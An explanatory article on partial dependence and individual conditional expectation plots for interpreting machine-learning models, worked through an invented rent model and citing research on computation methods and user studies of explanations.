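# Partial dependence and individual conditional expectation plots: what they show, where they mislead, and how people use them interactively

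## Predictive models on tables of data, and ways to explain them

Partial dependence (PD) plots and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots are among the techniques for explaining predictive models that are too complicated to read. Both show how a model's output changes as one of its inputs changes. A PD plot has one curve, the model's average prediction over many cases, while an ICE plot has a separate curve for each case. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, a page from the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, recommends drawing the two together, since an average can hide differences between cases and many separate curves can hide the average.

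### The model as a function

In a table of data, each row is a case, such as a flat, and each column is a feature, such as the flat's area. A training algorithm uses rows with known outcomes to produce a function f, the trained model, which takes the features of any case and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a quantity, such as a rent, or a probability, such as the risk of heart disease.

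Take an invented model of monthly rent in euros. Its features are the area in square metres, the floor, and a lift column that holds 1 if the building has a lift and 0 if it has none:

f = 8·area + 20·floor·(2·lift − 1)

The bracket equals 1 with a lift and −1 without one. Every square metre therefore adds 8 euros, while every floor further up adds 20 euros in a building with a lift and takes off 20 euros in a building without one. Four flats give these predictions, with an average of 550:

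| Flat | Area | Floor | Lift | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 0 | 400 − 20 = 380 |
| B | 50 | 4 | 1 | 400 + 80 = 480 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 0 | 640 − 40 = 600 |
| D | 80 | 5 | 1 | 640 + 100 = 740 |

Anyone can understand this model by reading its formula, but that is rarely possible with the models people train on real tables. Many of them consist of decision trees, in which each split compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right until it reaches an end point with a number. A random forest averages the numbers from many such trees. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. A standard boosting example from scikit-learn uses 500 trees of depth 4, which allows up to 15 splits per tree and 7,500 in all. Each split is easy to understand, but a single feature can appear in hundreds of them, at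 different thresholds and below different earlier splits, and the prediction is a sum over all 500 trees. Neural networks are no easier to understand, because they pass the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and a single weight can seldom be interpreted in terms of floors or rents.

The newest models for tables are even harder to express as a readable formula. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes tree ensembles as the main tool for prediction on tables, but *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that large pretrained networks have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks. TabFM is one such network, with about 400 million parameters, and it ranks first among those used without tuning on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark. It takes a user's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts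 outcomes for new rows in a single pass, without the usual training on that table. When the labelled rows are fixed, the network is a function from features to a prediction, and an analyst can probe it like any other.

### Global and local explanations

When analysts can't read a model's inner workings, they usually probe it by changing the inputs and watching the predictions. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* divides methods of this kind into local ones, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which describe the model's behaviour over a dataset. A local method could explain why the model predicts 740 for flat D, and a global one could show how predicted rents vary with area. A PD curve is global and a single ICE curve is local, but plotting all the ICE curves together also gives a global picture.

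In practice, people move between global and local analyses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers who start with global analyses to find the dominant variables and check that the model's behavior makes physical sense, then use local ones to examine a particular failure or a promising design.

### Additive structure and interaction

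How much a one-feature curve can convey depends on how the model combines its features. A model is additive if it is a constant plus one separate function per feature:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In an additive model, moving a flat from the first floor to the fourth changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the flat's other features are, so one curve per feature describes the model completely.

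An interaction is a departure from this pattern: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Subtracting one effect from the other reveals it. For a flat of any fixed area a, compare the move from floor 1 to floor 4 with a lift and without:

[f(a, 4, 1) − f(a, 1, 1)] − [f(a, 4, 0) − f(a, 1, 0)] = 60 − (−60) = 120

In an additive model the result would be 0. *FINCH* (2025), a paper on a tool for visualizing interactions, explains the same idea with curves. The main effect of another feature, the part due to that feature alone, shifts an existing curve up or down by a constant, as when winter lowers predicted bike rentals by the same amount at every point. Any difference that remains after the shift is interaction. For example, rent falls with floor in a building without a lift and rises with floor in a building with one, and no constant shift can turn the first line into the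 second. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses the word "reversed" only when context flips the direction of a feature's effect, not when it strengthens or weakens the effect.

*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) describes how almost any prediction function splits into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each group of two or more features. Three features give at most seven effects, but ten give up to 1,023, which is too many to inspect as plots. So people mostly plot the main effects and hope that the interactions are small.

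*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) shows that replacing a model with one plot per feature loses exactly the share of the predictions' variance that is not additive, the same loss as fitting an additive model in the first place. Even a small overall loss can remove the whole effect of one feature. Suppose area, floor and lift varied independently over the values in the table of flats. About 95 per cent of the variance in predicted rent would then be additive, but the other 5 per cent would contain the whole effect of floor, because the gains with a lift and the losses without one cancel on average.

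### Explanations that appear beside the curves

Interactive tools often show PD and ICE curves on the same screen as other explanations. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort the tools by the question a clinical researcher might have. A researcher would use PD and ICE plots to see how predicted risk changes when one variable changes.

To explain why one patient received a certain prediction, they recommend SHAP, the usual method of feature attribution. SHAP splits the gap between one prediction and the average prediction into a contribution per feature. It sets the features to the case's own values one at a time, records how the average prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. With the four flats as background data, the prediction for flat D is 190 euros above the average, and SHAP assigns 120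 of these to area, 65 to lift and 5 to floor. The floor's contribution of 5 euros is the average of two effects, because setting the floor to 5 lowers the average prediction by 30 euros if the lift has not yet been set and raises it by 40 if it has.

Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's overall accuracy depends on them. The analyst shuffles the values in one column, which breaks their link with the outcome, and measures how much accuracy drops. Each feature gets a single score, which doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction, whether its effect changes at a threshold, or whether it interacts with other features.

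A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a case that would change the model's prediction or decision. Suppose the model predicts a rent of 380 euros for flat A, and the landlord wants a prediction above 400. Adding a lift would raise the prediction to 420.

Generalized additive models (GAMs), by contrast, are readable from the start. *dnamite* (2025), a paper on a software package for such models, describes them as a sum of one "shape function" per feature, plus optional terms for chosen pairs of features. Plots of these functions therefore show the model exactly. A GAM would need a pair term for floor and lift to reproduce the rent formula.

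### The model and the world

All these methods describe f, and it is easy to mistake their results for facts about the world. A curve can show perfectly that the rent model adds 20 euros per floor in buildings with a lift, but this doesn't establish that a tenant would pay 20 euros more to live one floor higher. The 20 euros might come from something missing from the table, such as the building's age, if newer buildings tend to be taller.

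Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a well-known medical case from a 2015 paper by Caruana and others. A risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications, because such patients typically receive aggressive care, which the model did not take into account. An explanation that asthma lowers the predicted risk would have been correct about the model, but a hospital that took it as a fact about asthma and sent those patients home would have put them in danger. The same explanation is useful to someone checking the model, because it exposes the flaw.

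### What user studies measure

An explanation can also be accurate without helping the person using it, so researchers test explanations on people. One measure is task success, which is how often a person working with the model reaches the right answer. Understanding is objective if researchers test it, for instance by asking participants to predict the model's output, and subjective if participants rate their own grasp. Satisfaction is how much people like the explanation. Trust is an attitude, "perceived confidence in a system's competence" in the definition that *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) adopts. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's advice. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) separates over-reliance, following the model when it is wrong, from under-reliance, ignoring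 it when it is right. A high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another. For example, people may like a fluent explanation that teaches them nothing, and a person who understands a model well may trust it less because they have seen its faults. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations had positive effects on subjective understanding and mixed effects on objective understanding.

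*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people trusted an AI more with the type of explanation that left them less likely to catch its errors. Participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. They trusted the AI more when it listed the ingredients it had recognized than when it showed similar meals. Yet when its advice was wrong, they gave the right answer in 48 per cent of cases with the ingredient lists and 63 per cent with the similar meals. Overall accuracy did not reveal this difference, since participants who saw explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by agreeing with every recommendation.

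Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to whether an explanation is useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. One group received explanations with real content, another received empty ones that restated what they already knew, and a third received none. In the test that followed, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty ones, yet both groups were equally satisfied with the AI. People who did better on the test did think more highly of their practice session, whichever explanations they had seen.

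An explanation can raise people's ratings of a system while lowering their understanding of it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. A summary of the model's ranking criteria improved the managers' opinion of the dashboard but lowered their scores on five factual questions about what it showed. Scores fell at every level of AI knowledge; in the middle group, the average dropped from 2.68 correct answers to 2.20. A list of important features raised scores among managers who rated their own AI knowledge as high, although that group had started from an unusually low score.

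In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation graphics, including PD plots, with and without text about each written by a language model. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. The researchers did not test whether participants could read the graphics more accurately, so the text may have improved their understanding or only made them feel that they understood more.

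## The partial dependence function

Partial dependence began as an aid for interpreting boosted trees. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, showed how to build accurate models by adding up hundreds of small decision trees. These sums lacked the readability that people valued in single trees, so Friedman offered two tools to compensate: a ranking of the features by their influence on the predictions, and a plot for each of the most influential ones. Because a plot can only show a function of one or two variables, Friedman averaged over the other features.

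In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted the income of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other survey answers. The partial dependence curve for age peaked in the 45 to 54 bracket.

### Definition and algorithm

Write f(v, x_C) for the prediction when the chosen feature has the value v and the other features have the values x_C. The PD function is

PD(v) = E[f(v, X_C)] = ∫ f(v, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

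Here p is the marginal distribution of the other features, which means their distribution over all cases, whatever value the chosen feature has in each of them. Nobody knows p exactly, so analysts use the n rows of a dataset in its place:

PD(v) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, write the calculation as a short loop:

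1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as every value in the data or, to save time, the deciles.
2. Copy the table and put the first grid value into the feature's column in every row.
3. Run the model on the copy and average its predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other grid values, and plot the averages against the grid.

Computing PD does not require retraining the model. The rows can come from the training data or a separate test set. According to *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in mlr3book, the online manual of an R machine-learning library, this choice matters less for PD than for permutation importance because PD does not measure accuracy.

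The rent model from the previous section, f = 8·area + 20·floor·(2·lift − 1), is small enough to do by hand. Each column below shows the four predictions after one overwriting:

| Flat | Area set to 50 | Area set to 80 | Floor set to 1 | Floor set to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 m², floor 1, no lift) | 380 | 620 | 380 | 300 |
| B (50 m², floor 4, lift) | 480 | 720 | 420 | 500 |
| C (80 m², floor 2, no lift) | 360 | 600 | 620 | 540 |
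| D (80 m², floor 5, lift) | 500 | 740 | 660 | 740 |
| **PD (average)** | **430** | **670** | **520** | **520** |

The same averages give the PD at any area or floor. The floor-and-lift term contributes −20, 80, −40 and 100 euros in the four flats, or 30 on average, so the PD for area is 8·area + 30. For the PD for floor, the area term averages 8 · 65 = 520 euros. The floor-and-lift term adds 20 euros per floor in two flats and subtracts 20 in the other two, so it averages to zero and the PD is 520 at every floor.

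The PD curve for floor lies 30 euros below the average prediction of 550 because, in the data, the flats on high floors are the ones with lifts, and overwriting the floor values breaks that link. The height of a PD curve rarely matters much, though. Grömping (2020) points out in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* that the information is mainly in the changes from one value to the next, and that software packages shift the curves to different overall levels.

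### What the curve recovers exactly

Friedman identified two kinds of model for which the average gives a complete account of the chosen feature. In the first, the feature's contribution is a separate term, so that f = g(v) + h(x_C). Then

PD(v) = E[g(v) + h(X_C)] = g(v) + E[h(X_C)]

The last term does not contain v, so the curve is g shifted up or down by a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. For area, g is 8·area and the constant is 30. The income model also has this form, because Friedman built it from trees with a single split each. A sum of such trees has no interactions, so each curve fully described its feature's contribution.

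In the second kind of model, the feature's contribution multiplies the rest, so that f = g(v) · h(x_C). The same step gives

PD(v) = g(v) · E[h(X_C)]

and the curve is g stretched by a constant factor. This result is weaker than it looks, because the factor can be negative or zero. In the rent model, the part that involves the floor is 20·floor times (2·lift − 1). The second factor is 1 for two flats and −1 for the other two, so it averages 0 and wipes out the curve. If three of the four flats had no lift, it would average −0.5, and the PD would fall by 10 euros per floor. With three lifts, it would rise by 10. The model would be the same in all three situations, and only the mix of flats would differ.

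Most models fit neither form exactly. For these models, the PD is a summary, and its usefulness depends on how much the feature's effect varies from case to case. The individual curves in the next section show this variation.

### The average among cases that have the value

People easily confuse PD with the conditional average. To see how predictions vary with floor, an analyst could average the predictions for the flats that are actually on floor 4, then do the same for every other floor. This gives E[f(v, X_C) | X_S = v], where X_S is the chosen feature. If few cases have exactly the value v, the analyst averages over cases close to it. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls a plot of these averages an M plot, short for marginal plot, and notes that some software also uses "marginal plot" for PD plots.

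For area, the two averages agree on the four flats. The small flats have an average prediction of (380 + 480)/2 = 430 and the large ones (600 + 740)/2 = 670, because the floor-and-lift term happens to average 30 in both groups. For floor they disagree:

| Floor | PD | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 380 (flat A) |
| 2 | 520 | 600 (flat C) |
| 4 | 520 | 480 (flat B) |
| 5 | 520 | 740 (flat D) |

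With one flat per floor, the conditional average at each floor is just that flat's prediction, so it includes differences due to area. Grouping the floors evens out the areas, since each group has one small flat and one large one. The average is then 490 euros for floors 1 and 2 and 610 euros for floors 4 and 5. The 120-euro difference comes from the lifts, which only the upper flats have.

The conditional average can even show an effect for a feature the model ignores. A second rent model, 8·area + 100·lift, has no floor term. Its PD for floor is correctly flat at 570, but its conditional average rises from 520 on the lower two floors to 620 on the upper two. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where the effect of an omitted variable is attributed to one correlated with it. Friedman had already rejected conditional averaging for the same reason. In an additive model,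 the conditional average equals g(v) + E[h(X_C) | X_S = v], and the second term changes with v unless the features are independent.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus a disturbance, and x₂ measures the disturbance alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. Its PD for x₂ falls by one for each unit increase in x₂, matching how the model uses it. The conditional average is flat, because cases with a high x₂ also have a high x₁ and the two cancel. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also finds that the conditional average for such a variable vanishes.

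Grömping shows how large the gap can become, using the model 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂, in which x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. The PD for x₂ is 210 + 0.5·x₂ whatever the correlation between the two features, so it rises from 230 at x₂ = 40 to 240 at x₂ = 60. Over the same range, the conditional average rises from 212 to 265 when the correlation is 0.9 and falls from 248 to 215 when it is −0.9.

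On real data the difference may be small. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) plots both curves for a car insurance model, and they look fairly similar for the most important feature, the driver's bonus-malus level (a rating based on past claims).

The conditional average is still the right choice for descriptive questions, such as what the model typically predicts for flats on the fifth floor. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for using it to measure the effect of the floor itself. PD also has a drawback, because it uses predictions for flats such as A moved to the fifth floor without a lift. A later section covers what happens when the data contain nothing similar.

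### Cost, and shortcuts for trees

A PD curve with k grid values on n rows takes k·n predictions. The area curve above took 2 · 4 = 8. A curve with 100 grid values on 10,000 rows takes a million, and curves like this for 50 features take 50 million. A plot of two features with 100 values each has a grid of 10,000 points, so it takes 100 million predictions on the same rows.

One remedy is to use fewer rows. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, suggest computing the curve on random samples of, say, 100 and 200 rows and checking that the two curves closely agree.

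For decision trees, Friedman found a way to calculate PD without going back to the data. The calculation starts at the top of a tree with a weight of 1. At a split on the chosen feature, it follows the branch that fits v. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by the share of training rows that went that way. The PD for the tree is the sum of the end-point values times their weights, and the trees' results combine into the result for the whole model. In scikit-learn, this is the "recursion" method, the default for PD plots of tree-based models that support it. The general method of overwriting and predicting is "brute", which ICE curves require.

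The shortcut is only an approximation. Suppose half of a city's flats are on low floors and half on high ones, and that 20 per cent of the low flats and 80 per cent of the high ones have a lift. A model predicts 500 euros without a lift and 600 with one, whatever the floor. Half of all flats have a lift, so the exact PD for floor is 550 throughout. If a tree represents this model with a single split on lift, the shortcut also gives 550. But a tree that splits on floor first and then on lift can make the same predictions. For a low floor, the shortcut follows the low branch, where 80 per cent of the training rows lack a lift, and gives 0.8 · 500 + 0.2 · 600 = 520. For a high floor it gives 580. The shares below the floor split come only from flats on that side, so the shortcut computes the conditional average instead of the PD.

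Liu and colleagues prove that more data does not eliminate this kind of error. Their proof covers a popular fast version of SHAP that uses the same approximation, and they show that this version can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions. They also tested Friedman's shortcut on boosted trees for 96 benchmark datasets, comparing the importance it gave the leading effects with the results of an exact calculation. On 33 datasets, at least one effect was off by more than 30 per cent. The exact calculation had errors that large on 9 datasets when it used a sample of only 100 rows. In a model of US census incomes, with the shortcut, age during the prime working years appeared to affect predictions for husbands and wives in the same way, while the exact method showed a slight extra gain for husbands.

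Their own algorithm, FastPD, is exact and still fast. It uses the fact that a tree's prediction is constant within each end point, or leaf. If leaf j has the value cⱼ, the PD of the tree is

PD(v) = Σⱼ cⱼ · [v fits leaf j] · (share of all rows whose other features fit leaf j)

where the bracket is 1 if v lies within the leaf's limits for the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The share does not depend on v, so the algorithm computes it once per leaf and reuses it for every grid value. It also counts all rows, which is the step the shortcut gets wrong. In the example above, half of all flats have a lift, so a low floor gets 0.5 · 500 + 0.5 · 600 = 550 from either tree. With 8,000 rows, 8,000 evaluation points and seven features, the direct method took almost four hours to compute the PD functions of all combinations of features, and FastPD took 1.3 seconds.

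The newer algorithm in *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) is faster still. The paper compares run times on a fraud detection dataset with 397 features and more than 400,000 rows. Scikit-learn would take an estimated 19 hours to compute exact curves with 100 grid values for every feature. FastPD took 99 seconds and WOODELF++ took 15 on an ordinary processor. With five grid values per feature, scikit-learn's version of Friedman's shortcut took 3.3 seconds and the exact calculation in WOODELF++ took 14.5, so speed is no longer much of a reason to accept the approximation.

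Faster computation also removes the need for a coarse grid. A hypothetical fraud model might react to people who leave their salary at a form's default value of 60,000, and even a grid of 1,000 values could miss that number. Wettenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by placing grid points at the thresholds where the trees split on the feature. Tree predictions are constant between thresholds, so these points reproduce the complete curve. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 such points were enough, while 100 evenly spaced points still blurred where the curve jumps.

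### Categories, pairs and scales

For a categorical feature, the grid is the list of categories, and bars replace the curve. The feature lift has two categories: with no lift in any flat the average prediction is 460, and with a lift in all of them it is 580. In a bike rental example in Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, the bars for the four seasons are similar, except that the model predicts fewer rentals in winter and slightly fewer in spring. Software can mishandle categories. According to the release notes on R-universe, a site for R packages, the popular package pdp had used shifted category codes in its tree shortcut for one type of boosted model, which gave categories incorrect values. Comparing the result with that of the brute method would expose an error like this.

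A two-feature plot sets both features at once and shows the averages as a surface or a heatmap. For floor and lift in the rent model, the PD is 520 + 20·floor·(2·lift − 1):

| | Floor 1 | Floor 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lift | 500 | 420 |
| Lift | 540 | 620 |

The table shows what was missing from the flat floor curve. *Function Trees* (2024) notes that if two features do not interact, their joint surface is the sum of their separate curves, apart from a constant. The joint plot then adds nothing new. In Friedman's paper, two features clearly interact in a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemistry. When gallium was at its lowest, zirconium made very little difference to the prediction, but its effect grew as gallium increased. The same was true with the two elements reversed. Two features are the practical limit, since plotting a third would require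 another dimension.

For models that predict a probability p, the analyst must also choose a scale. Many classifiers compute a sum in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert the sum to a probability. Suppose a change in blood glucose adds 1 to every patient's log-odds of diabetes. A patient whose log-odds start at −4 goes from a probability of 1.8 to 4.7 per cent, and a patient who starts at 0 goes from 50 to 73 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the PD rises by exactly 1 for any group of patients. On the probability scale, the rise depends on the patients, and for these two the PD goes from 26 to 39 per cent. Converting their average log-odds to probabilities gives a different result, a rise from 12 to 27 per cent.

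Friedman's result for additive terms therefore holds here on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale, which most readers would prefer. Defaults also vary, so readers need to check the axis before comparing two plots. An example for version 0.6.0 of pdp on RDocumentation (2017) plots a diabetes model's curve for glucose on both scales, with log-odds as the default.

### Marks for the data

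A PD curve looks the same where data are plentiful and where they are scarce. Friedman put small marks along the axis at the deciles of the feature, and this "rug" is still the usual remedy, although some plots use a histogram. In Molnar's bike rental model, predicted rentals stop falling when the wind rises from 25 to 35 km/h. The marks show that there were few such days, so the curve probably levels off because the model had too little data to learn the effect of strong wind, not because cyclists tolerate it.

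In a plot of two features, a rug on each axis is not enough, because a combination can be rare even when both of its values are common. R-universe's *Introduction to pdp* shows an option for drawing the heatmap only inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every observed pair.

### Importance from the spread of a curve

If the curve for one feature moves a lot and the curve for another hardly moves, it is natural to call the first feature more important. Greenwell and colleagues turned this into a score. For a numerical feature with K grid values, it is the standard deviation of the PD values:

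I = √[ (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (PD(vₖ) − mean PD)² ]

For a categorical feature, the importance score based on partial dependence (PD) is the range of the PD values (largest minus smallest) divided by four, which roughly estimates their standard deviation.

In a linear model whose features are independent and spread evenly over the same range, the score ranks features by the size of their coefficients. Greenwell and colleagues simulated data from 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ with a little noise. The score for x₂ should be 5/3, or about 1.67, times the score for x₁, and the estimated ratio was 1.65. In a harder test, they trained a neural network on ten features, only five of which affected the outcome. The score ranked those five highest, but two older methods based on the network's connection weights each ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The score works for any model that can make predictions,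 and computing it requires producing the partial dependence curves.

On the four flats, area gets a score of 170, lift gets 30 and floor gets 0. Part of the gap between area and lift arises because numerical and categorical features have different formulas. Lift is a column of zeros and ones, and if the analyst declares it numerical, the first formula gives it 85 instead of 30, with the same model and the same two PD values. The scores of numerical and categorical features are therefore hard to compare. Molnar adds that every distinct value counts equally in the score, whether it occurs in one row or in thousands. Greenwell and colleagues warn that outliers can make the PD values fluctuate, and suggest more robust measures of spread.

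The floor's score of 0 is the most serious problem, because the model uses the floor in every prediction. If we swap the floors of flats A and B, both predictions fall by 60 euros. If the original predictions had been correct, both would now be wrong by that amount, and permutation importance would reflect this error. A flat PD curve means only that the feature's effects average to zero over these rows, which happens either when the model ignores the feature or when the feature raises some predictions as much as it lowers others.

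## Individual conditional expectation curves

A flat PD curve can hide effects that cancel out, which an analyst can check for by plotting the predictions before averaging them. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for every case and called the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot.

### From one average to many curves

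For case i, the ICE curve is

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

The chosen feature runs through the grid values v, while the other features stay at the values recorded for that case. These are the steps of the PD calculation without the averaging. Putting the averaging back gives

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ ICEᵢ(v)

so the PD curve is the mean of the ICE curves. After a brute-force PD calculation the ICE curves cost nothing extra, because the program has already made all the predictions. *midr* (2025), a paper on an R package for interpreting black-box models, uses the other common name for a single curve, "ceteris paribus" (other things equal).

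The word "conditional" here means that the other features are fixed at one case's values. It does not refer to the conditional average from the previous section.

In the rent model, f = 8·area + 20·floor·(2·lift − 1), the four flats have these curves for floor:

| Flat | ICE curve for floor | At floor 1 | At floor 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 m², no lift) | 400 − 20·floor | 380 | 300 | −80 |
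| B (50 m², lift) | 400 + 20·floor | 420 | 500 | +80 |
| C (80 m², no lift) | 640 − 20·floor | 620 | 540 | −80 |
| D (80 m², lift) | 640 + 20·floor | 660 | 740 | +80 |
| **PD (average)** | **520** | **520** | **520** | **0** |

The PD curve for floor is horizontal because it averages two ICE curves that rise by 20 euros per floor and two that fall by 20, so it matches none of the four flats. For area, all four ICE curves rise by 8 euros per square metre, so the PD curve has the correct shape for every flat, though not the correct level.

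### A simulation with a hidden effect

Goldstein and colleagues showed the same cancellation in a trained model, using simulated data with a known formula:

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The term 1[X₃ ≥ 0] equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The slope of Y with respect to X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and −5 + 10 = +5 otherwise. Each slope applies to half of the cases on average, so the exact PD for X₂ is flat.

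Yet X₂, whose effect is positive or negative depending on X₃, accounts for about 89 per cent of the variance in Y. X₁ accounts for about 0.1 per cent, but its PD curve rises by 0.4 over its range. An importance score based on the spread of the exact PD curves would therefore rank X₁ above X₂.

The researchers drew 1,000 cases and trained boosted trees on them. The model's PD curve for X₂ was nearly flat, suggesting that X₂ hardly mattered, although a scatterplot of X₂ against Y showed an obvious relationship. The ICE plot also showed the relationship. Its curves formed two groups of roughly straight lines, one with slopes near +5 and the other with slopes near −5.

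### Parallel, fanning and crossing curves

If the chosen feature does not interact with the others, f = g(v) + h(x_C), and the gap between the curves of cases i and j is

ICEᵢ(v) − ICEⱼ(v) = h(x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − h(x_C⁽ʲ⁾)

The gap does not depend on v, so the curves are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues used this to check a model that could have learned an interaction from noise. They simulated Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise and fitted a generalized additive model with an unnecessary term for the product of X₁ and X₂. The ICE curves for X₁ were nearly identical parabolas at different heights, so the unnecessary term had little effect on the model's predictions. The PD curve alone could not have shown this, because a model with strong interactions can have the same PD curve.

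Curves that fan out show that the feature's effect differs in size between cases. This happens when the model multiplies a function of the feature by a function of the other features, f = g(v) · h(x_C), because each case's curve is then g scaled by its value of h. If h is negative for some cases, their curves are also upside down.

Curves that cross also indicate an interaction, because parallel curves never meet. Where two curves cross, the two cases change places in the model's ranking. The feature can still affect both cases in the same direction, since a steep rising curve can overtake a shallow one. Opposite effects can also occur without a crossing, as with the four curves for floor, none of which cross between floors 1 and 5.

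In a clinical example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, some patients' curves for one predictor are U-shaped while others run in a single direction, so no average curve could represent both.

Whether curves are parallel also depends on the scale. In the previous section's diabetes example, the two patients' glucose curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability. Before reporting an interaction in a classifier, an analyst should check whether it also appears in log-odds.

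Parallel ICE curves show that the chosen feature's contribution is additive over the cases and values plotted. If the curves are not parallel, the feature interacts with others, but the plot does not show which ones or what form the interaction takes. The objection in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) that ICE plots do not expose a model's structure, such as whether it adds or multiplies its terms, therefore holds only for curves that are not parallel.

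### Centred curves

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. In the rent example, the flats' areas separate the curves by 240 euros, three times as much as any of them changes over four floors. A centred ICE plot removes the differences in height by subtracting each curve's value at a chosen point v*:

cICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(v*, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)

All curves are then zero at v*, and their height elsewhere is the change in the prediction from its value at v*. With v* at floor 1, the curves for flats B and D both follow the line 20·(floor − 1), and those for A and C both follow −20·(floor − 1).

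Goldstein and colleagues centred the ICE curves of a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston census tracts. The PD curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. After centring at the lowest age, the ICE curves spread upwards and downwards, and the differences reached about 14 per cent of the range of prices. On the same data, the pdp package's documentation page *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves* shows that the centred curves for the number of rooms separate above about 6.5 rooms.

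The choice of v* affects how the plot looks. Varying X₃ instead of X₂ in the exact formula from the simulation gives curves that are level except for a jump of 10·X₂ at X₃ = 0. Centring at −1 makes the curves coincide to the left of the jump and spread out to the right, and centring at +1 does the reverse. A reader might conclude from the first plot that the cases differ only at high values of X₃, or from the second that they differ only at low values, although both plots contain the same jumps. Goldstein and colleagues found that centring at the minimum or maximum of the feature was easiest to interpret. But data are often sparse at the ends of the range, and if the model behaves oddly there for one case, centring shifts that case's entire curve.

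### Derivative curves

A derivative ICE plot avoids this choice, because it shows the slope of each curve:

dICEᵢ(v) = ∂f(v, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) / ∂v

If f = g(v) + h(x_C), every case has slope g′(v), so the derivative plot shows a single line. In the rent model, the derivative plot for area has one line at 8, and the one for floor has two lines, at +20 and −20.

Goldstein and colleagues add a panel below the plot with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of v. For area it is zero at every value, and for floor it is 20. When it varies, its peaks mark the values where the slopes differ most between cases. For X₃ in the simulation, the slopes differed strongly only where X₃ was between about −0.025 and 0.025, around the point where the formula switches. In the Boston model, the slopes for the age of homes were all close to zero below a value of about 60. Above it, some were positive and others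 negative.

Derivative plots need care with tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps. The slope of a step function is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so the software smooths each curve before estimating its slope. The result therefore depends partly on the smoothing. Molnar's textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* calls derivative plots slow to compute and "rather impractical".

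### Colouring by a second feature

After seeing an interaction in the curves, the analyst still has to find the other feature involved. One way is to colour each curve by the value of a second feature, using separate colours for categories or a light-to-dark scale for numbers. Colouring the floor curves by lift puts all the rising curves in one colour and all the falling ones in another. Colouring them by area does not separate the rising curves from the falling ones, because each size of flat has one of each.

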